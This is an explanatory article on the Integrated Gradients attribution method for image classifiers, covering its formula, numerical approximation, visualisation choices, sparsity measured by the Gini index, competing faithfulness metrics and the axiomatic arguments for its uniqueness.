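# Integrated Gradients on image classifiers: how the pixel maps arise, why they can be sparse, and whether they are faithful

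## What an attribution map claims, and what sparse and faithful mean

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017 as a method for explaining a neural network's output in terms of its input. On an image classifier, it produces an attribution map, which gives each pixel a number for its share in the network's decision. In many of these maps, a small fraction of the pixels holds most of the weight and the rest of the image is nearly blank. Whether such a map shows that the network relied on those few pixels and disregarded the others depends on how the method calculates the numbers and on what "sparse" and "faithful" mean. Researchers use "faithful" in different ways.

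An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image (784 for a 28 × 28 greyscale picture) and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Most classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the raw scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to 1. An explanation concerns one class's score at a time, and papers differ on whether to use the logit or the probability. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the logit in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, while Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) used the probability in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. The two can give different maps because the probability of "cat" also depends on all the other scores, so a pixel can raise it just by lowering the score for "dog". With either choice, the class has to stay fixed when the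 image changes, a condition that Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) include in their definition in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

The gradient of the score gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the score rises as that pixel gets brighter and all the others stay the same. For a score that is a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same for every image. For a neural network, it describes only how the score responds to small changes to one particular image. Sarpong and Commey give an example with a single pixel, where the score is 1 − e^(−5x) and x runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Turning the pixel from black to white raises the score from 0 to about 0.993, but the curve is nearly flat by x = 1, where the gradient is only about 0.034. Judging importance by the gradient there would make the pixel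 seem nearly irrelevant, although it accounts for the entire score.

The attribution methods considered here are meant to measure the larger of these two numbers. They take the difference between the image's score and the score of a reference image, called the baseline, and divide it among the pixels. Integrated Gradients does this by adding up gradients along a path from the baseline to the image, and for the single pixel above it returns the full 0.993. Attributions can also be negative, which means that a pixel counts against the class.

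The output "bird, 0.97" doesn't show whether the bird, the branch under it or a watermark in the corner produced the score, which is the information an attribution map is meant to add. Shanklin and colleagues say this matters to a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and to a developer looking for the spurious feature behind an error. Lenders in the United States, who work with tables rather than images, have a legal duty to give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal. In each case a wrong explanation does harm of its own, because the clinician or developer then pursues the wrong cause. A map also makes a claim only about the model, not about the disease or the bird, and Sarpong and Commey warn against reading an attribution of 0.2 as a forecast that one more unit of brightness would change the score by 0.2.

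### Measuring sparsity

The oldest measure of sparsity counts the entries that are exactly zero. It works badly for attribution maps because a pixel with an attribution of one millionth counts the same as a pixel with a large one, so a trace of noise is enough to make a map look dense. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, checked fifteen common measures against six desirable properties. Only the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, had all six. Chalasani and colleagues later applied it to attribution maps.

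To compute it, take the absolute values of the d attributions and sort them in ascending order, so that v_1 is the smallest and v_d the largest. Write ‖v‖₁ for their sum. Then

G = 1 − 2 · Σ (v_k / ‖v‖₁) · ((d − k + ½) / d), summed over k from 1 to d.

The sum multiplies each pixel's share of the total by a factor that shrinks as the pixel's rank rises. If the top-ranked pixels hold nearly all of the total, the sum is small and G is high. For four pixels the factors are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. In the map (0, 0, 0, 1) the last pixel holds the whole total, so the sum is 0.125 and G = 1 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.75. In a map with four equal values every share is 0.25, so the sum is 0.5 and G = 0. The map (1, 2, 3, 4) has G = 0.25.

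For d pixels, the highest possible value of G is 1 − 1/d. Chalasani and colleagues give it as 1.0, which is wrong for four pixels, where the maximum is 0.75, but makes little difference for an image, since the maximum at 784 pixels is already 0.9987. If we order the pixels from weakest to strongest and plot their cumulative share of the total against the fraction of pixels, G is twice the area between that curve and the diagonal.

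Multiplying all attributions by the same factor leaves the Gini index G unchanged, so a brighter display does not make a map sparser by this measure. G also doesn't depend on position, so a compact patch on the bird's beak has the same G as the same values scattered across the sky. Adding zeros raises G. Four equal values have a G of 0, but the same four values with four zeros added have a G of 0.5. A border of pixels with zero attribution therefore raises G.

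On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, even an ordinarily trained network can reach a high Gini index because most of each image is black. Chalasani and colleagues therefore reported how much the index rose from one network to another on the same data, rather than relying on its absolute level. For the same reason, a Gini index from handwritten digits can't be compared directly with one from photographs.

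They argue for sparse maps on the grounds that people need short explanations. A customer, a data scientist or a regulator asking about a loan decision would like the reasons in simple terms, and a sparse attribution lets them list only the features that contributed noticeably. They describe a sparse attribution as one in which only a few features have large values, and those features are the ones truly predictive of the output, with the irrelevant ones near zero. The Gini index measures whether only a few features have large values, but not whether those features are the predictive ones.

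### Plausibility and faithfulness

A map's Gini index can be computed from its numbers alone, whereas its faithfulness also depends on the classifier. The standard definitions come from work on language. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can be one without being the other. For example, a separate text generator could learn from human-written explanations and then supply one for each decision of a model. Its output may be highly convincing, but nothing ties it to how the model reached the decision. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

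*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) applies the distinction to images. A map is plausible if the pixels it marks lie on the object a person would look at. It is faithful if the pixels it marks as important are important to the model.

It is easy to mistake a map that looks right for a faithful one, and the early literature on Integrated Gradients contains a clear example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) quotes the 2017 paper's claim that its maps are "better at reflecting distinctive features of the input image" than plain gradients. The evidence for this was a set of example images. Mucsányi and colleagues accept that the maps may trace the objects more cleanly, but say that whether the classifier used those outlines is an entirely different question. They call the mistake confirmation bias: checking an explanation against what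 people think the attribution should be, without investigating whether the model based its prediction on it. This can also lead people to discard a useful map, because if a model relied on a cue unknown to them, a map showing that cue would look wrong.

A common way to score an attribution map is to threshold it, draw the tightest box around the largest connected region, and count a success if that box overlaps sufficiently with a box that a person drew around the object. This procedure does not test whether the map shows what the classifier used. If a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a faithful map would highlight the snow and fail the test, while a simple edge detector that traces the animal might well pass despite having no connection to the classifier. When a map looks odd, the method may have failed on a sound classifier, or it may have correctly exposed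 a fault in the classifier, and Mucsányi and colleagues see no way to tell which from the picture alone.

Faithfulness also differs from usefulness. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, an experiment reviewed by Mucsányi and colleagues, people studied a classifier's decisions together with maps. They then predicted its output on new images or, in one task, identified leaves themselves. Faithfulness scores poorly predicted how much a method helped. The correlation was negative on two of the three tasks, and on the third, which used ImageNet photographs, no method improved on the baseline without maps.

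### Working definitions that disagree

No one can directly measure whether a map "reflects the model's reasoning", because no one has the correct map for a trained network to compare it against. Researchers have therefore replaced this definition with tests, which measure different things.

Most tests of faithfulness remove pixels. If the map is right, erasing the pixels with the highest attributions should lower the score a great deal. Shanklin and colleagues describe two versions of this test, both originally for text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when the selected features are removed, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected features are kept, and a small drop is good. The two measures can disagree when pixels are redundant. Suppose the score equals the larger of two pixel values, both pixels are white, and the map selects only the first.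 Its sufficiency is perfect, because the first pixel alone gives the full score. But its comprehensiveness is as bad as it can be, because the score stays the same when that pixel is removed and the second remains. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often near-duplicates, so this can also happen with real images. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of classifiers for remote-sensing images, notes cases in which removing a small number of pixels has no meaningful effect on the prediction.

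Nielsen and colleagues object to testing a map by removing pixels. The removed pixels have to be replaced, usually with black or an average colour, and the filled patches create sharp contrasts that were absent from the classifier's training data. The score may therefore fall because of the patches rather than the missing pixels. They instead shift all pixels by small amounts in proportion to the map's values and record how quickly accuracy falls.

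Testing small changes measures something different from testing removal, as the single-pixel example suggests. Suppose we add a second pixel, so that the score is 1 − e^(−5x₁) + 0.5·x₂, and both pixels are white. Painting the first pixel black lowers the score by 0.993 and painting the second black lowers it by 0.5, so the first matters more under removal. If we instead dim each pixel slightly, the score falls at rates of 0.034 and 0.5, so the second matters about fifteen times as much. A map that ranks the first pixel higher is therefore right under the removal test and wrong under the small-change test, though neither test is in error.

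Even a single formula can cover both cases. A measure called infidelity takes a change I to the image, computes the change in score that the attributions φ predict for it, and averages the squared error:

INFD = E[ (φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ].

Lower infidelity is better. Sarpong and Commey point out that what it measures depends on which changes to the image one samples. The formula tests robustness to noise if the changes are random noise over the whole image, and removal if they are confined to a few pixels. Two papers that report "infidelity" can therefore be measuring different properties.

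A third approach is to build a case where the answer is known in advance. In one design that Mucsányi and colleagues describe, researchers write a caption such as "cab" or "zebra" into the corner of each training image and control how often it disagrees with the picture. If the caption is always right, the classifier will very probably rely on it, so a faithful map should highlight it. If the captions are mostly noise, the map should not highlight them. This approach comes closest to checking whether a map meets the definition of faithfulness, but it uses a classifier built for the test, and the result may not hold for others.

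All of these tests measure only the classifier's output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that when some pixels are erased, the classifier can produce the expected score through a different internal computation from the one behind its original prediction. Insertion and deletion scores would not show this change.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that for any two of the metrics infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, there is a model, an image and a pair of explanations that the two metrics rank in opposite order. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers not to claim faithfulness until the ground truth is settled, whereas Shanklin and colleagues regard faithfulness as one requirement that leaves some choices open, and ask evaluators to justify those choices by the intended use. The second position seems more workable.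 *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes it concrete: an attribution is faithful relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance if it predicts their effects within that tolerance. A second condition is that the model's training must have prepared it for those interventions. Ordinary image classifiers will often fail this condition because they have rarely seen half-erased photographs.

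A sparse map is faithful if the model ignores the pixels the map leaves blank, and its sparsity is then a fact about the model. If the model uses those pixels, the map is misleading, and more so because it looks tidy. The map alone doesn't show which is true, as two toy classifiers with four pixels each illustrate. The first has the score x₄. The second has the score x₄·(1 − x₁), so it needs pixel 4 to be white (1) and pixel 1 to be black (0). Both return a score of 1 on the image (0, 0, 0, 1). With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients also gives both the same map, (0, 0, 0, 1), with a Gini index of 0.75, because it multiplies by each pixel's distance from its baseline value, which is zero for pixel 1. But if pixel 1 is turned white, the first classifier's score stays at 1 while the second's falls to 0. A removal test that paints pixels black would miss this difference because pixel 1 is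 already black.

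## How Integrated Gradients computes a map

In the single-pixel example above, the gradient at the input was small. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, motivate their method with a case where it is exactly zero. Their network has one input and one ReLU, the function max(z, 0) that many image classifiers apply between layers:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

In a model with a single input x, suppose the score rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Between a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 2, the score rises by 1 because of x, yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0. For linear models, practitioners often multiply each coefficient by its feature value to see what the feature contributed. Using the gradient in place of the coefficient here gives 2 × 0 = 0, so x gets no credit for the rise.

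Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. The gradient is 1 on the first half of that path, from 0 to 1, and 0 on the second half, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the change in x, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1, the whole rise in the score.

### The formula

For an image x, a baseline x′ and a score F, the attribution of pixel i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

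The number α marks the position on the path, from the baseline at α = 0 to the input at α = 1. At any α, every pixel has changed by the same fraction, α, of the difference between its baseline and input values. With a black baseline, the image at α = 0.3 is the input at 30% of its brightness.

The factor in front of the integral is the pixel's displacement, or how far its value is from the baseline. The integral is the average gradient for that pixel over the path. The displacement is in units of brightness and the gradient is in units of score per unit of brightness, so their product is an amount of score. A pixel needs both factors to get a large attribution, which is why pixel 1 got zero in the toy classifiers above. Captum, an explanation library for the PyTorch framework, has an option in its *Integrated Gradients* implementation to leave out the displacement. The result, called a local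 attribution in the documentation, is the average sensitivity to each pixel instead of a share of the score.

A two-input toy network from a PyTorch forum thread, *Manually calculating integrated gradient*, shows both factors. Its score is ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (3, 1). At position α on the path, the inputs are 3α and α, so the outer ReLU receives 2α − 1, which is negative until α = ½. The gradient is 0 up to that point, then 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The averages over the whole path are ½ and −½, and multiplying them by the displacements of 3 and 1 gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5. These add up to 1, which equals the rise in the score. Multiplying the inputs by the gradient at (3, 1) would give 3 and −1, which add up to 2, twice the rise.

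### Why the attributions add up

The agreement in these two examples is an instance of completeness, the property that the attributions sum to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. The proof reduces the image to one variable. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the score at position α, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). The fundamental theorem of calculus gives

F(x) − F(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα.

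As α increases, pixel i changes at the constant rate x_i − x′_i. By the chain rule, the rate at which the score changes is the sum of what all the pixels contribute:

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i.

If we put this into the integral and integrate each term separately, the term for pixel i becomes exactly IG_i(x). Hence

Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

A ReLU's gradient jumps at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues state the result for continuous scores whose gradients jump only on a set of measure zero, and they note that networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling meet this condition.

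The attributions sum to the photograph's score minus the baseline's score. If the classifier gives the black image a probability of 0.3 for the class, the attributions divide up only the part of the photograph's score above 0.3. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore advise developers to check that the baseline's score is near zero, so that the attributions cover nearly the whole score. Completeness fixes only the total, so a curved path from the same baseline to the same image gives the same total but may divide it quite differently among the pixels.

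### The algorithm

A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, applies Integrated Gradients to a photograph of a fireboat spraying water. The classifier is Inception V1, which distinguishes 1,001 classes. The tutorial covers the first six of the calculation's seven steps, and a longer version covers the last.

1. Choose the class and the score. The tutorial uses the softmax probability of "fireboat".
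2. Choose the baseline, here a black image of 224 × 224 pixels.
3. Form the interpolated images. For 50 steps there are 51 of them, running from black through ever brighter versions of the photograph to the photograph itself.
4. Compute the gradient of the score at each of these images. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each gradient consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.
5. Average the gradients over the images, separately for each of the 150,528 values.
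6. Multiply each average by the displacement of that value from the baseline.
7. Add up all the results and compare the total with the difference between the two scores.

Integrated Gradients works without changing the network. It requires one gradient computation per interpolated image, and these are independent, so a computer can process them in batches. The final map for the fireboat photograph puts more weight on the water cannons and the jets of water than on the boat. The classifier gives the full photograph only about a 40% probability of being a fireboat. Most of the rise to that value happens before α = 0.6, and the curve is nearly flat after that.

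### How many steps

Steps 3 to 5 replace the integral with a sum. In the version that Sundararajan and colleagues give, with m steps,

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, summed over k from 1 to m.

With m = 1, the only image in the sum is the input, so the formula becomes the gradient times the displacement, which was 0 for the one-ReLU network. With m = 5, the sum uses that network's gradients at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Two of the five gradients are 1 and the others are 0, so the attribution is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With m = 21, it is 0.952, within 5% of the true value.

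Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They advise checking the total attribution against the difference in scores and increasing m if the two don't match. For a translation network, which they describe as highly nonlinear, they used 100 to 1,000 steps.

A sum with too few steps can miss the part of the path where the score changes. Suppose one pixel's value x goes from 0 to 1 and the score is min(20x, 1), which rises from 0 to 1 by x = 0.05 and then stays flat. If a 16-step sum takes its first sample at x = 0.0625, the gradient is 0 at every sample, so the pixel gets an attribution of 0 even though it accounts for the entire score. If the sum starts at the baseline and stops one step short of the input, it includes the gradient of 20 once and gives 20/16 = 1.25, which is above the correct value of 1.

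Something similar happens in real classifiers. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, ran the method on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs that the network InceptionV3 classified correctly, and measured how far the total was from the difference in scores. The mean relative error was 71% with 16 steps, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and 6.6% with 128, which is still above the 5% tolerance. The gradients changed fastest near α = 0.1, where the darkened photograph first becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. Sixteen evenly spaced steps put only one or two samples in the first tenth of the path.

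Placing the samples more densely where the gradients change fastest reduced the error at 16 steps from 71% to 40%. At 128 steps it made almost no difference (6.6% against 6.5%). *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) describes the same shortage of samples in a variant that concentrates on the part of the path where the score changes, but reports that uneven spacing has only a minor effect on standard Integrated Gradients. Uneven spacing is therefore mainly a way to reduce computation, and it is probably unnecessary with several hundred steps.

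The check in step 7 can miss errors because errors in different pixels can cancel. If two pixels should each get 0.5 and the sum gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the total is still 1. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in the total equals the numerical error of the path integral, and on that basis uses the gap to measure accuracy. But the proof covers the integral for all inputs together, so it doesn't guarantee that any one pixel's value is accurate. Swain and Singhi point out that the gap is only a lower bound on the pixels' combined error.

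The hidden error has been measured for some small networks. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) showed how to compute the integral exactly for networks whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the straight path from the baseline to the image divides into a finite number of segments, each with a constant gradient. The exact attribution can then be computed from one gradient per segment, weighted by the segment's length. Sotoudeh and Thakur used three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs, and a black baseline to compare the exact maps with approximate ones that used enough steps for the attributions to add up to about the right total. The approximate attributions were still off by 25%, 24% and 45% on average.

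The three networks needed an average of 137, 150 and 269 steps to get within 5% of the exact attributions, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of each step (the trapezoidal rule) lowered this to 92, 92 and 223, though some images did worse. In some cases, 5 steps happened to give an accurate map while 4 or 6 gave a poor one. Increasing the number of steps until the total first matches can therefore stop at a chance match. It is safer to double the number of steps and check whether the map changes.

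Later work confirms that the number of steps needed depends heavily on the network. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses the same kind of integral to divide a score among the routes through a network instead of among pixels. On 1,012 images with a black baseline, the error in the total was below 1% of the score difference even at the smallest number of steps, except on InceptionV3, where it was still 17% at 64 steps. The ranking of the most important routes took more steps to settle, but on the vast majority of images the ranking at 64 steps overlapped by more than 90% with the ranking at 512.

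Captum uses 50 steps by default. It places them by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces and weights the samples unevenly and is very accurate for smooth curves, so the InceptionV3 errors for evenly spaced steps don't apply directly here. Captum reports the gap in the total only on request, so a user who keeps the defaults gets no indication of the map's numerical error.

Numerical error can make a map denser or sparser. Swain and Singhi describe the usual symptom as noise, and in their picture of a spoonbill, better-placed samples removed some of the speckle around the bird. Such speckle makes a map denser. But if the samples miss the part of the path where a pixel's gradient is nonzero, as in the example with min(20x, 1), the map loses a pixel that belongs in it.

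### Probability or logit

The choice of score in the first step can blank a pixel too. Write z_i for the logits and y_i for the softmax probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, start from the derivative of the softmax:

∂y_c/∂z_i = y_c(δ_ic − y_i), where δ_ic is 1 if i = c and 0 otherwise.

Raising the logit of class c increases its probability y_c at the rate y_c(1 − y_c), and raising the logit of another class i decreases y_c at the rate y_c·y_i. These effects sum to zero over all classes, so a pixel that raises every logit equally does not change y_c.

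Integrated Gradients can produce different maps for the same network and image, depending on whether we explain a logit or a probability. Take a classifier with two classes and two pixels, where the cat logit is 4a + 2b and the dog logit is 4a. Both pixels are white (1) and the baseline is black (0). If we explain the cat logit, pixel a gets 4 and pixel b gets 2. The probability of "cat" depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 2b, and rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.88 at the image. If we explain this probability, pixel a gets 0 and pixel b gets 0.38.

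Lerma and Lucas prefer to apply Integrated Gradients to the class probability rather than the logit. Adding the same function of the image to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities, so two networks can give identical probabilities for every image and still have very different logit maps. The training loss also depends on the logits only through the probabilities. The gradient of a probability nearly vanishes once the classifier is confident, which is a common objection to using it. The derivative of the probability y_c with respect to its own logit is y_c(1 − y_c), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99. Lerma and Lucas think this matters less for Integrated Gradients, because the method also collects gradients from earlier on the path, where the probability is still changing.

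*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) makes the opposite recommendation, because methods that integrate gradients did better in its experiments when they explained logits. The two results don't contradict each other. The algebra shows that logit maps can differ between networks with identical outputs, but not which score gives the more useful map of a particular network. The choice of score matters for sparsity because it can remove pixels from the map, so comparing the Gini indices of two maps means little if one explains a logit and the other a probability.

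### From numbers to a picture

The calculation gives a list of numbers, and someone still has to decide how to draw them. The method's code repository, *Integrated Gradients* (Dhamdhere, Mudrakarta and colleagues), keeps the algorithm and the drawing in separate libraries. This separation is useful because drawing choices alone can make a dense map look sparse.

A colour image has three attributions per pixel, but a heatmap usually shows one value per pixel. The documentation of Julia-XAI, a set of explanation tools for the Julia programming language, lists several ways to combine the three. The table shows the result of each for two pixels. In pixel A, the red, green and blue attributions are +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. In pixel B, all three are +0.1.

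| Way of combining the channels | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0.3 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 0.51 | 0.17 |

A plain sum makes pixel A vanish and pixel B stand out, while the other three methods make pixel A the stronger of the two. Captum's drawing function adds the signed channels and then takes the absolute value, so pixel A is blank in its pictures. TensorFlow's tutorial takes the absolute values before adding, which makes pixel A more than twice as strong as pixel B. The same attributions can therefore look sparser in one library than in the other.

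The plain sum preserves completeness, so the pixel values still add up to the difference in scores, and pixel A correctly gets a total of zero because as a whole it added nothing. But a classifier that responds to colour can produce attributions of opposite sign within one pixel. If the score is red minus green, every grey pixel has a sum of zero, yet tinting it red would raise the score. A blank pixel therefore does not necessarily mean that the network ignores it. This problem doesn't arise for greyscale images such as the MNIST digits, which have only one channel.

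Parts of a map can also be blank because of how it displays positive and negative attributions. Captum draws absolute values by default, but it can show only the positive or only the negative attributions instead. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The borders of the lesions received positive attributions, shown in green, and the interiors received negative ones, shown in red. A map of only the positive values would have shown each lesion as a ring.

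The attributions are then scaled to brightness. If the strongest pixel sets the top of the scale, a single extreme value can make everything else look black, so most libraries clip the largest values. Captum sorts the pixels by absolute attribution, finds the value at which the running total reaches 98% of the whole, and gives full colour to pixels at or above that value. signxai, another explanation library, clips at a percentile of the pixels, regardless of their share of the total attribution.

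Consider a map of 100 pixels in which one pixel has an attribution of 99 and all the others have 1. The 99 weak pixels together hold half of the total, so Captum sets its threshold at 99 and clips nothing. The weak pixels appear at about 1% of full colour, and the picture looks like a single dot on an empty background. Clipping at the 98th percentile of the pixels instead sets the threshold at 1, so all 100 pixels appear at full colour. This lowers the map's Gini index from 0.49 to 0. *Visualizing Results*, part of the documentation for another library, Zennit, warns that normalisation can greatly change how interpretable a heatmap is.

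Rescaling each picture to its own maximum can also make a map whose values are all close to zero look as vivid as any other. Captum issues a warning when the scaling value falls below 0.00001, but a reader who sees only the finished picture won't see it.

Some pictures show the map multiplied by the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for their ImageNet examples, and Captum offers it as an option. The result is easy to read because the objects stay recognisable. With a black baseline, though, the displacement is the pixel's brightness, so brightness is already a factor in the attribution and the multiplication applies it again. If a white pixel and one at 10% brightness have the same average gradient, their attributions are in the ratio 10 to 1, and multiplying by the photograph makes it 100 to 1. Dark areas can therefore look empty even if their attributions are substantial.

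## What the axioms guarantee and what a zero attribution means

Even if the integrals are computed exactly and drawn without distortion, the map is informative only if they are the right numbers to assign to the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for them from axioms, meaning properties that any reasonable attribution method should have, and claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind that has them all. They did not rely on experiments because, in every test they could think of, a bad result could come from the altered images, a misbehaving model or a misbehaving attribution method, and they saw no way to tell which. Later papers closed gaps in the original argument, but even the repaired axioms don't let a reader conclude that a classifier ignores a pixel with an attribution of zero.

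### The axioms

- Sensitivity (a): if the image and the baseline differ in only one pixel, and their scores differ, that pixel gets a nonzero attribution.
- Sensitivity (b), also called "dummy": if the score does not depend on a pixel at all, that pixel gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that return the same score for every image get the same attributions, however their layers are built.
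- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Completeness: as proved above, the attributions add up to the difference in scores.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two pixels never changes the score, and the two have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Integrated Gradients has all six properties wherever its integral exists. If the score does not depend on a pixel, that pixel's gradient is zero all along the path, and so is its attribution. Linearity holds because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. Implementation invariance holds because gradients depend only on the function a network computes. The plain gradient fails sensitivity (a), as the one-ReLU network above showed. DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, two methods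 that pass the score back through the network layer by layer, fail implementation invariance because they replace gradients with differences over a finite step. The chain rule does not hold for such differences, so rewriting a network without changing its output can change the map.

The integral does not always exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with a black baseline and both pixels white. The straight path runs along the line x₁ = x₂, where neither partial derivative exists. Software still returns a map. If a library sets the gradient of a ReLU at zero to 0, as is common, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives attributions of (0, 1), while ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives (1, 0). Both formulas compute the maximum, so implementation invariance fails here in practice.

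### Paths and cost sharing

Integrated Gradients belongs to a family that Sundararajan and colleagues call path methods. Let γ(α) be any route from the baseline (α = 0) to the image (α = 1). The attribution of pixel i is then

A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂x_i · dγ_i/dα dα.

The second factor is the rate at which pixel i changes. On the straight path, this rate is constant and equals the displacement, which recovers the Integrated Gradients formula.

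For the score x₁·x₂, with a black baseline (0) and both pixels white (1), the straight path attributes ½ to each pixel. If pixel 1 instead brightens first and pixel 2 afterwards, pixel 1 gets an attribution of 0, because its gradient is 0 while pixel 2 is still black. Pixel 2 gets the whole score of 1, because pixel 1 is already white when pixel 2 changes. Reversing the order gives the whole score to pixel 1.

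The Shapley–Shubik method, on which the explanation method SHAP builds, averages over all such orders and also gives ½ each here. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000! orders, too many to go through, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. The orders also include images in which some pixels have their final values and others are still black. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such images, which may be very unlike the training data, could distort the attributions.

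Both methods come from the economics of cost sharing, where the problem is to divide the cost of a common project among parties that want different amounts from it. Party i demands x_i, and F(x) is the cost of meeting all the demands. Aumann and Shapley published the straight-path solution in 1974. For an image classifier, the pixels correspond to the parties, their displacements to the demands, and the rise in the score to the total cost.

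### The uniqueness claim and its repair

The 2017 argument had two steps, and neither holds as stated. The first is that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues took this result from a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman. The second is that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

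Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that Friedman's theorem relies on assumptions that fit cost sharing but not classifiers. It assumes that higher demand never lowers the cost and that nobody's share is negative. A classifier's score can fall as a pixel brightens, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. With negative attributions allowed, the four axioms are also satisfied by paths on which a pixel's value reverses direction, which Friedman's theorem does not cover.

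For the score x₁·x₂, such a path can give pixel 1 a negative attribution even though brightening that pixel never lowers the score. One such path goes once round the square of possible images, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Pixel 1 gets −1 and pixel 2 gets 2, which add up to 1, as completeness requires. An average over paths that only move forward cannot give pixel 1 a negative attribution.

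A path that doubles back can also violate sensitivity (a), which the 2017 paper presented as a consequence of completeness. For example, if the score is x₁·(1 − x₂), the baseline is black (0, 0) and the image is (1, 0), only pixel 1 differs from the baseline. But a path through (0, 1) and then (1, 1) attributes the whole score to pixel 2 and none to pixel 1. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that completeness implies sensitivity (a) only under further conditions, such as a monotone path, along which no pixel's value reverses direction.

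Their fix adds an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no pixel gets a negative attribution if moving pixels from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the score. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the monotone path methods and averages of them. Shapley–Shubik is one of those averages, so these axioms alone do not single out Integrated Gradients.

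The second step fails because symmetry preservation applies only to pixels with equal values. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021), Lerma and Lucas showed that a path can be straight wherever the axiom applies and curved elsewhere. They regard their counterexample as artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines, which are still the simplest choice. An appendix to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* gives an explicit path of this kind:

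γ_i(t) = x′_i + (x_i − x′_i) · t^((x_i − x′_i)²).

Two pixels with the same baseline and input values stay equal along the path, so symmetry holds. But if the baseline is (0, 0) and the image is (1, 0.5), the exponents are 1 and 0.25, and pixel 2 is halfway to its final value when pixel 1 is a sixteenth of the way to its own. For the score x₁·x₂, this path attributes 0.4 to pixel 1 and 0.1 to pixel 2, while Integrated Gradients attributes 0.25 to each.

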